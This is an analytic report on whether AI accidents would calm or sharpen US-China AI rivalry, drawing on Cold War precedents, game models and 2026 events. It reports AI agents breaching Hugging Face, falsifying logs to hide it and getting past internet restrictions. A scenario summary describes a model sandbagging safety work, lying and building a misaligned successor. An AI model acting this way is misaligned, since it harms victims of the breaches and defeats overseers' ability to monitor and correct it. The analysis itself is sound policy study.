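People may also disagree about whether a warning shot has happened. In a remark quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the writer Gwern says that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot by definition stops short of disaster, so one person can call an event a warning and another can call it a minor bug. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quoted one expert who saw clear evidence of catastrophic risk and another, Heidy Khlaaf, who blamed a faulty reward function and poorly understood sandboxing.

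Gradual change makes recognition even harder. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that AI systems have already tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that most people dismissed the attempts because they were rare and the settings contrived. Each slightly more competent attempt may then be less surprising than the last, so beliefs might never make the jump from 2 to 10 per cent in the earlier arithmetic.

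Even an undeniable disaster might bring the wrong response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* goes through several candidates:

- A pandemic would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped to cause it. The company whose system was misused might have kept no records, or might prefer to hide them. Governments would also want AI's help in fighting the disease.
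- A leap in military ability, such as one drone with AI-written software defeating ten others, would impress generals and probably bring more investment. If there were any backlash, it might come only from governments that were behind.
- A cyberattack on critical infrastructure would be easier to trace to AI. The most likely response is to use more AI for defence, although the post thinks people might lose faith in that defence if the disruption continued.

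Several of these responses would widen the prize gap. For example, a government that decides it needs the best AI to survive the next cyberattack has another reason to fear coming second.

The counterargument is that a prepared government can use even an accident that fits its policy badly. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government and used the September 11 attacks to push for it. Officials who already wanted to stop superintelligence could similarly use a small disaster caused by a much weaker system. To stop a race between two countries, though, they would need equally prepared allies in the other country's government.

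*Why AGI is not like climate change* is more pessimistic, and predicts that any visible damage from AGI will come too slowly, if at all, to change the game. Like much of the writing against waiting for a warning shot, its pessimism supports acting now, and that case only requires showing that a warning shot might fail to calm the race. It is harder to show that an accident would intensify the race. The best reasons to expect this are that an accident could make the prize look larger, and that each side may believe the rival's AI is the dangerous one.

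### What to watch for after an accident

Speeches in favour of mutual restraint would be weak evidence of an assurance game, because a government in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rival to stop. A government's offer to open its most advanced laboratories to inspection would be better evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would be taking a large risk. The evidence would be stronger if both governments agreed on what had gone wrong.

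It would count against the cancellation argument if the leading country slowed its best project before its rival had visibly slowed. That would suggest the leader thought its own restraint lowered the danger, or that part of the loss would fall on it alone. To count as evidence, the slowdown would have to cover secret projects as well as public releases. The evidence would be weaker if the slowdown came years before anyone could deploy AGI, because Tan's argument is about a race that is nearly over.

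If an accident intensified the race by raising the perceived prize, it should lead to more military spending on AI and more secrecy, even if it happened at home and the government blamed its own engineers. If the saviour premium were the cause, the race should speed up after accidents in the rival's laboratories, and officials would cite the rival's poor safety standards as a reason to hurry.

If an accident didn't change the race, the governments might not have believed the warning, or they might have believed it but seen no point in stopping alone. Their spending on protection could help show which. A government that disconnected its power grid from outside networks and stockpiled vaccines against an AI-made disease, while still racing at full speed, probably believed the warning. In that case, more proof of the danger would do less to change its behaviour than evidence that its rival would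 also stop.

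## What have past disasters and the AI incidents of 2026 done to rivalry?

After a disaster, rival states have sometimes reached an agreement within months, but they have also blamed each other, hidden the facts or built more weapons. People remember the agreements better, so they may overestimate how often a disaster helps. The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) warned in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that researchers who study only cases with the same outcome can mistake whatever those cases share for the cause of the outcome. The table below therefore adds two less famous accidents to five well-known events.

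Table 13. What rival states did after seven shocks

| Event | What followed | Time taken | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, October 1957 | New US agencies for military research and space | 4 and 10 months | Missile building on both sides |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, then a ban on all but underground nuclear tests | 8 and 9 months | Underground tests, growing Soviet arsenal |
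| Thule bomber crash, January 1968 | US-Soviet agreement to report nuclear weapons accidents | 3 years 8 months | Deployment of more warheads |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, April 1979 | Public American accusation | 11 months | Secret Soviet weapons programme |
| False missile alarm, November 1979 | Technical repairs in the United States | Months | Nuclear forces on alert |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | Reactors of the same type |
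| COVID-19, from late 2019 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, without the United States | Over 5 years | Dispute over the virus's origin |

Seven hand-picked cases can't show how often a shock leads to cooperation. Sputnik was not an accident, but it shows that an event can intensify rivalry when it makes winning look more valuable without drawing attention to the technology's dangers.

### Cuba and Chernobyl

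During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war while exchanging messages that took hours to arrive. Nikita Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Two days later he had his reply read out on Radio Moscow to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, and their leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

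The United States and the Soviet Union had both included faster communication between leaders in their disarmament proposals earlier in 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis. They had also been discussing a nuclear test ban since 1958 but couldn't agree on inspections. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept two or three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It didn't cover underground tests, where inspections would have mattered most. A secret AI training run is more like an underground test, since it leaves no fallout for a rival to collect.

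The treaty is still in force and greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race. Both countries carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it. *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories* (Norris and Kristensen, 2010) estimates that the Soviet stockpile grew from about 3,300 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986. Some of that growth was already planned, but the crisis had also taught Soviet leaders what it was like to negotiate from weakness.

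Historians also disagree about how much of the treaty to credit to the crisis. In *A Constructed Peace*, Marc Trachtenberg (1999) treats the treaty as part of a wider settlement over Germany, in which both superpowers wanted West Germany to remain without nuclear weapons. Public anger about fallout had also been growing since the 1950s. The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to complete the negotiations their diplomats had started.

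In the chicken model, *k* is the extra loss that occurs only when both sides race. The two governments learned about this loss from the crisis. The hotline reduced it by making an accidental war less likely, but gave neither side a reason to build fewer missiles.

Chernobyl led to agreements even faster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing to the world until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had voluntary guidelines from 1984 and 1985 on reporting accidents and sending help. Negotiators turned them into two draft conventions in about four weeks that summer, and states adopted both on 26 September.

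The notification convention requires a state to report an accident if its radiation could threaten safety in another country. It does not require states to run fewer reactors, and reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. Agreement was also easier because no country could dominate the others by building the next power station first, which in the RAND model's terms means *G* was close to zero.

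Even this modest duty depends on states admitting what happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that no government had reported releasing. Olivier Masson and colleagues (2019), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, traced it to the southern Urals. Russia, which has a large nuclear reprocessing plant there, denied responsibility.

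### Sputnik, Sverdlovsk and COVID-19

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. President Eisenhower thought it posed no new military threat and tried to limit the response. *The Sputnik Challenge* (Divine, 1993) describes how Eisenhower failed to persuade the public or Congress. Within a year the United States had created the Advanced Research Projects Agency and NASA, and had passed a law to fund scientific education.

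Sputnik also fed the belief in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In September 1961, American intelligence cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 intercontinental missile launchers, so there was no such gap. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Correcting a belief about a rival does not necessarily undo the programmes the belief helped to start.

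The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, could more reasonably be called a warning. In April 1979 a military laboratory released spores that killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials publicly raised their suspicions in March 1980, but President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) confirmed that the laboratory was the source by showing that most victims had been downwind of it on the same day.

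Ken Alibek (1999), a former senior official in the Soviet programme, recounts in *Biohazard* that after the accident the government moved production to Kazakhstan and expanded it. He and his colleagues believed the United States had a secret programme of its own. A government that fears being the only one without a weapon can respond to an accident by moving the work somewhere more remote instead of cutting it back.

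The Soviet government tried to hide both Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl. Fallout from Chernobyl drifted over Sweden, and the government had to explain the accident within days. The Soviet Union also had a very different leader by then, Mikhail Gorbachev rather than Leonid Brezhnev, so detection was not the only change.

COVID-19 was a far larger disaster than either, but it did little to bring the United States and China together. Nobody has established whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley in 2020, weeks after Australia called for an independent inquiry, though Beijing cited dumping. The United States announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization (WHO), reversed the decision under President Biden and then announced its withdrawal again. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without the United States.

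Americans' opinion of China was falling before the pandemic and kept falling during it. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share with an unfavourable view rose from 47 per cent in 2018 to 60 per cent in 2019 and 73 per cent in the summer of 2020. In the 2020 survey, 78 per cent put a great deal or a fair amount of the blame for the virus's global spread on the Chinese government's early handling of it. When people can blame a rival for an accident, cooperating with that rival may become less popular just when it becomes more useful.

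### Accidents that few people remember

In January 1968, an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, an air base in Greenland with a radar meant to warn of a Soviet attack. *The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993) argues that if the bomber had destroyed the radar, American commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a war. After the crash, the United States stopped flying nuclear weapons on routine airborne alert.

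In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. This agreement is the closest Cold War precedent for a US-China channel on AI incidents. It took more than three years and came as relations were generally improving. It did not limit the number of weapons, and both sides added thousands of warheads in the following decade.

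On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise got into the live American warning system and showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the danger, and the United States changed how it tested the system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. The two governments still did not agree to take their missiles off alert. Sagan found that military organisations often protected their reputations after near misses, which made it harder to learn from what had gone wrong.

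These cases suggest that an accident more easily leads rivals to make their competition safer than to compete less. Chernobyl also fits this pattern, though more loosely. A government gives up little that it values when it signs a notification agreement, but it might lose the lead if it accepts a limit on the technology.

### Why a shock sometimes changes policy

Political scientists call a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event a focusing event. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland (1997) compared American responses to hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that focusing events moved an issue further up the political agenda where organised groups were ready to use them. For example, an oil pollution law had been stuck in Congress for well over a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed it the following year. In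 *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, John Kingdon (1984) described opportunities for policy change as windows that open when a recognised problem, an available policy and favourable politics come together, and soon close.

The IAEA's guidelines and the hotline both fit this account well. But Birkland and Kingdon mostly studied a single country, where one legislature could pass a law. An accident may open a policy window in Washington but not in Beijing.

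Opinion polls on nuclear power give some idea of how strongly the public reacts to a disaster, and for how long. In CBS News polls, Americans' support for building more nuclear power stations fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, and was 34 per cent after Chernobyl. It had recovered to 57 per cent by 2008, then fell to 43 per cent in March 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan.

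The recovery took many years, long enough to negotiate a treaty. But the polls were about power stations, and respondents didn't have to consider what would happen if a rival kept building them. An experiment on AI could describe the same accident to everyone and vary only whether it happened in an American or a Chinese laboratory, and whether China had offered to stop. If support for restraint rose only among people told of the Chinese offer, the accident would have led the public to see the situation as an assurance game. Respondents' preferences would be closer to harmony if support rose in every group.

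### The AI incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

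METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked. Voice of America, the US-funded broadcaster, adds that the agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, and that Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

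Other laboratories had similar failures. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites.

The companies admitted responsibility for the 2026 incidents, and outside investigators examined the worst one, so there was no years-long argument over blame like those after Sverdlovsk and COVID-19. But the incidents did little visible damage, and they showed that AI could coordinate a large cyberattack, a capability any military would want.

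### Pauses, pledges and a refusal to brake

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it had also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

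These pauses were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in training got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a broader pause, covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters.

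OpenAI, a company at the front of the race, had therefore slowed down without waiting for China or even for its American competitors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI's slowdown is some evidence against Tan's claim that holding back alone gains nothing, though OpenAI also had private reasons. A senator had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and a company that can't control its agents may lose customers. Private losses like these don't cancel out in Tan's model.

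Dario Amodei went further in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Such an offer makes sense in an assurance game, because each company can check what the other is doing. But the companies firmly committed only to the evaluators, who make racing more visible without forbidding it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, even though Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

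President Trump did not want to slow the race either. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal force that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

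Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led much of the diplomacy with China, also kept stressing the importance of winning the AI race. He warned in September, after two months of news about American AI agents breaking into other people's computers, that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed technological risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, according to *Радио Китай* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

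The subject returned under Trump in the spring of 2026. In May, Bessent was discussing safeguards for the most powerful models with China. He mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model, and expected similar leaps from Google and OpenAI. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* also reports that he did not think such talks would happen if China were ahead. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 11 July 2026) reports that a May summit in Beijing produced an agreement to start a new round of AI safety talks. The former officials Chow interviewed saw the talks partly as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

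The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of regular trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At these talks, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

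Xi then visited Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general) and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both, calling the first a dialogue on AI, and said that the next round would be in November. Neither country had agreed to slow down. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump had said of the technology before the summit, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same. Xi talked instead about keeping AI under human control.

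The governments also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it must not drift towards global governance. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations to play a central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported.

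Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to have a direct channel for serious incidents. He said there would be more risks to manage as AI advanced, but that the countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that technical-level conversations had taken place but were unfinished. He had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

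Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety. Trump told an economic summit in the city that AI had a few bad elements but that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day.

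The clearest result came on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must be involved before any major military operation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying this had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

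The agreement covers more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, if both sides understand it as Bessent described it. But it limits how armies may use AI, so a country could obey it while developing AI as fast as possible. It would also be hard to verify, since an inspector who found a human in the chain of command would still have to judge whether that person was really making the decision.

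### Did the incidents cause the diplomacy?

The main reason for doubt is that Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk about AI safety two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In May, Bessent was worried about what the newest models could do, which is a kind of warning but not an accident.

The two governments were also improving relations on many other subjects. They were cutting tariffs, extending a trade truce and setting up boards for trade and investment. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that when they agreed to the AI channel, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Trump and Xi had planned four meetings in one year and needed something to announce at each. A dialogue on AI would probably have followed even without the summer's incidents.

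The incidents are more likely to have influenced what the dialogue was about. The US proposed incident alerts in September, and Bessent listed uncontrollable autonomous agents among the possible topics, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. When VOA asked experts what should trigger a notification, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites in either country, which closely resembles what had just happened. If the US had drafted the incident channel before 11 July, that would be strong evidence that the breach had little influence even on the choice of topics.

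So the incidents probably turned a general conversation about risk into a plan for reporting accidents, much as the Cuban crisis gave new urgency to existing proposals. There is much less sign that the incidents changed how either government compared *c* with *G*. Washington tightened its chip rules, kept talking about winning and rejected international limits. Bessent's remark about dangerous Chinese models also shows a little of Tan's saviour premium, since it implies that American AI is safer, even though the year's best-documented accidents came from American companies.

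Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. According to VOA, he thought China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up, which complicated cooperation. He still thought talking could build confidence.

### Is notification a form of restraint?

Notification is different from restraint and can even work against it. In the earlier game of chicken, *G* was 10, *c* was 4 and *k* was 15. If the incident channel made accidental war so much less likely that *k* fell to 5, a country would gain more than it lost by joining a race. The game would become a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries raced and each lost 9. The average loss was only 7.6 in the chicken game, where each country chose at random because it could not predict the other. If *k* fell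 to 2, both would still race, but each would lose 6, which is less than in the chicken game.

But if *k* was already below *G*, both countries were going to race anyway, so the channel leaves both better off. Cutting *k* from 5 to 1 reduces each country's loss from 9 to 5. This seems closer to the situation in 2026, because neither government showed much sign of yielding out of fear of war.

A channel can also encourage restraint indirectly, because an official warning makes an accident common knowledge between the two governments. Over time, reports sent through the channel might show which kinds of system fail most often. Neither side would need to trust the other's promises about the future, though both would have to trust the reports.

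The September announcement did not say what counted as an incident or what each side would have to report, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The experts who spoke to VOA had different thresholds in mind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would probably fall short of Chan's threshold, but it would meet Triolo's. Read literally, Triolo's would exclude the breach in Australia because it happened outside both the United States and China.

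A low reporting threshold would produce more warnings, but the rival would learn something from each one about the reporting country's security and its models' abilities, so governments might report less honestly. With a high threshold, they might learn of a dangerous pattern only after somebody had been badly hurt.

The channel also depends on companies telling their own governments what has happened. Triolo said that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In July, even that would not have been enough at first, because OpenAI took until 20 July to conclude that its agents were probably responsible for an attack that had begun on the 11th. If the target had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have known about a large attack by American software for nine days before Washington could explain it.

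## Which games do published scenarios of great-power strategy assume?

Published scenarios about AI and great-power rivalry seldom include payoff tables, but a reader can infer each government's preferences from the choices it makes in the story. Much of the plot follows from how each side ranks racing alone, mutual restraint, mutual racing and restraining alone.

The two countries in these scenarios rarely rank the possible outcomes the same way, because one of them is ahead. Panellists in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) made a similar point about the real competition and cautioned against treating it as a simple or symmetric race.

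### A lead that pays for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compares this advantage with the American-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers. If superintelligent systems produced a century of military progress in less than ten years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

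He also thinks a close race would be extremely dangerous. A country two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety", while one two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead. If engineers needed a six-month delay at a critical point to make sure they could control the system, the country with the two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead, but the one with the two-month lead would fall four months behind.

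In the RAND model, *c* is the same whether the race is close or lopsided. In Aschenbrenner's argument, it falls as the lead grows, so fear of catastrophe becomes a reason for the United States to build faster now. His argument holds only if the United States gets far ahead. In 2024 he rated the best Chinese models no higher than the second tier of American ones, and thought a comfortable lead was possible if American laboratories stopped leaking their secrets. The Asia Society has since put the gap at two or three months. By Aschenbrenner's own reckoning, that would leave almost no time for safety work if automated research took off today.

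He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent, so each would be tempted to break the treaty in secret and win before anyone could respond. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so either side would have gained very little by cheating and building a few more.

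This is a prisoner's dilemma with few rounds left. Aschenbrenner mentions both the incentive to break out and the fear that others will act on it, but only the incentive distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. If governments thought the winner would probably lose control of its system, the incentive would shrink. They would still fear their rival, but inspections could ease that fear. Katzke and Futerman use this reasoning to arrive at a trust dilemma even though they accept a decisive advantage for the sake of argument.

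### A deal on the winner's terms

Aschenbrenner does expect a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He thinks China would have no other option.

Elsewhere in the chapter he also describes a last attempt to sabotage the American project, and says that the incentives for a first strike would at first be "tremendous". The deal faces the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. Suppose China values a kept promise at 30, a broken one at 0 and sabotage at 20. It should accept the deal only if it thinks the United States is more than two-thirds likely to keep its promise, and the United States is about to become strong enough to break it without punishment.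 If sabotage were worth only 5, a chance above one in six would be enough. The peaceful ending therefore depends on how much damage China could do and on what the Americans could do in response.

His precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology. That regime restrained many countries without the bomb. But the Soviet Union, the main rival, had tested a bomb in 1949 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognised nuclear power. So the precedent is better evidence about how other countries might respond to an American victory than about how China would.

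### AI 2027 and the committee vote

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, read it. According to the AI Futures Project's introduction to *AI 2027*, the story aims to predict accurately and should not be taken as a recommendation.

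The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. By August, AI is speeding up OpenBrain's research 25-fold and DeepCent's 10-fold, and DeepCent is two months behind.

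In the scenario, China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while American companies have 70 per cent. China seeks an arms control treaty, without success. American diplomats sketch what a treaty might look like, but the White House prefers to extend the American lead and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres if that lead is threatened.

In September, signs appear that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company. Agent-3, an older system that helps monitor it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to spoil the work. OpenBrain's safety researchers write a memo about this, which somebody leaks to the press. The story splits when a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep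 using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. By November, DeepCent is three months behind and China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. China's leader fears that the United States could overthrow his government, and Chinese researchers have convinced him that the systems may be out of control. OpenBrain's leaders ask the American president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees.

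In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain questions isolated copies of Agent-4, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the system down. It then builds Safer-1, whose reasoning humans can read. Safer-1 speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the president closes the AGI projects of five other American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent.

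### Two votes and one payoff

"AI 2027" has two endings, and which one happens depends on the votes of two members of a committee of ten. Up to the vote, the evidence about Agent-4 and China's distance behind are the same in both. In the slowdown ending, public anger and the members' own fears lead the majority to give more weight to the danger, so the endings differ in one perceived payoff.

The RAND model can't produce the slowdown ending because *c* drops out of the comparison when China races, so even a very frightened committee would keep racing. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead make the danger depend on what the leader does with its own system. Their slowdown is close to the Subversion world of Roussel and colleagues, in which the leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race.

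The slowdown also requires the United States to keep its lead despite its caution. Safer-1's 20-fold speed-up is twice what DeepCent had in August, although DeepCent would have improved since, and OpenBrain more than doubles its computing power. If DeepCent had owned as many chips as OpenBrain, the same vote might have given China the lead. The happier ending therefore depends heavily on the assumed distribution of chips. The United States becomes more careful but keeps racing, so this ending isn't an example of mutual restraint.

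China makes all its apparently cooperative moves while it is behind in the race. It approaches American diplomats in August, joins other countries' calls for a pause in October and offers concessions in November. A country that expects to lose wants a pause even if it would race when ahead, so Washington could learn little from these offers about whether China was in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Chinese proof that Agent-4 was dangerous would have been more useful to the Americans than another offer, because it might have changed how they ranked the outcomes.

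China also never attacks the leading project, although its hawks discuss moving against Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, expect a state that is behind to resort to sabotage. In both accounts, the leader is close to dominance and the laggard knows it. They differ on whether the laggard prefers risking war to losing, and that preference determines whether the race ends with a winner or in a standoff.

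In the race ending, the two countries finally reach an agreement in 2029. They stop their arms build-up and replace both AI systems with a jointly designed successor, under international monitoring. The inspectors confirm the replacement, but the American and Chinese systems are both misaligned and have designed the successor to serve themselves. It kills nearly everyone in 2030. Neither government cheated, so better verification of the swap would not have helped. The two-player models leave out this possibility because they include no adviser or negotiator with payoffs of its own.

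### How the dates are holding up

The AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on track. For example, the scenario predicted that coding agents would score 85 per cent on a standard programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75 per cent. If all progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the committee's vote would move from October 2027 to early 2029.

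The scenario did anticipate the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out. (The blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who is one of the scenario's authors.)

The political predictions look weaker. In the scenario, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, but in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no sign that China was determined to race to superintelligence. The real governments also opened a dialogue on AI that year, and nothing similar happens in the scenario.

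OpenBrain's dominance at home has not come true either. In the original, other American companies trail it by three to nine months. Several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, so the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. In the original, a one-month delay uses up half of OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent but leaves it ahead at home, whereas in the new version the same delay eliminates its domestic lead. OpenBrain would therefore have to persuade its American rivals to slow down too, or the government would have to make them.

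### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the two governments do make a deal to stop the race. It is a recommendation, and the group considers it only plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the scenario, the United States and China first declare their computing power and pause all new training, according to a summary by the blogger hardlyworking1, *Executive summary*. Inspectors would probably check that the chips were running only existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes at a controlled pace. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

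The extra time makes restraint easier to sustain. In RAND's repeated-game example with six-month rounds, restraint fails when AGI is about a year away and holds when it is about ten years away. The deal loses some of that advantage if both sides know the date is 2040, because each might want to break away shortly before. The last step would therefore need to leave neither country much to gain from being first.

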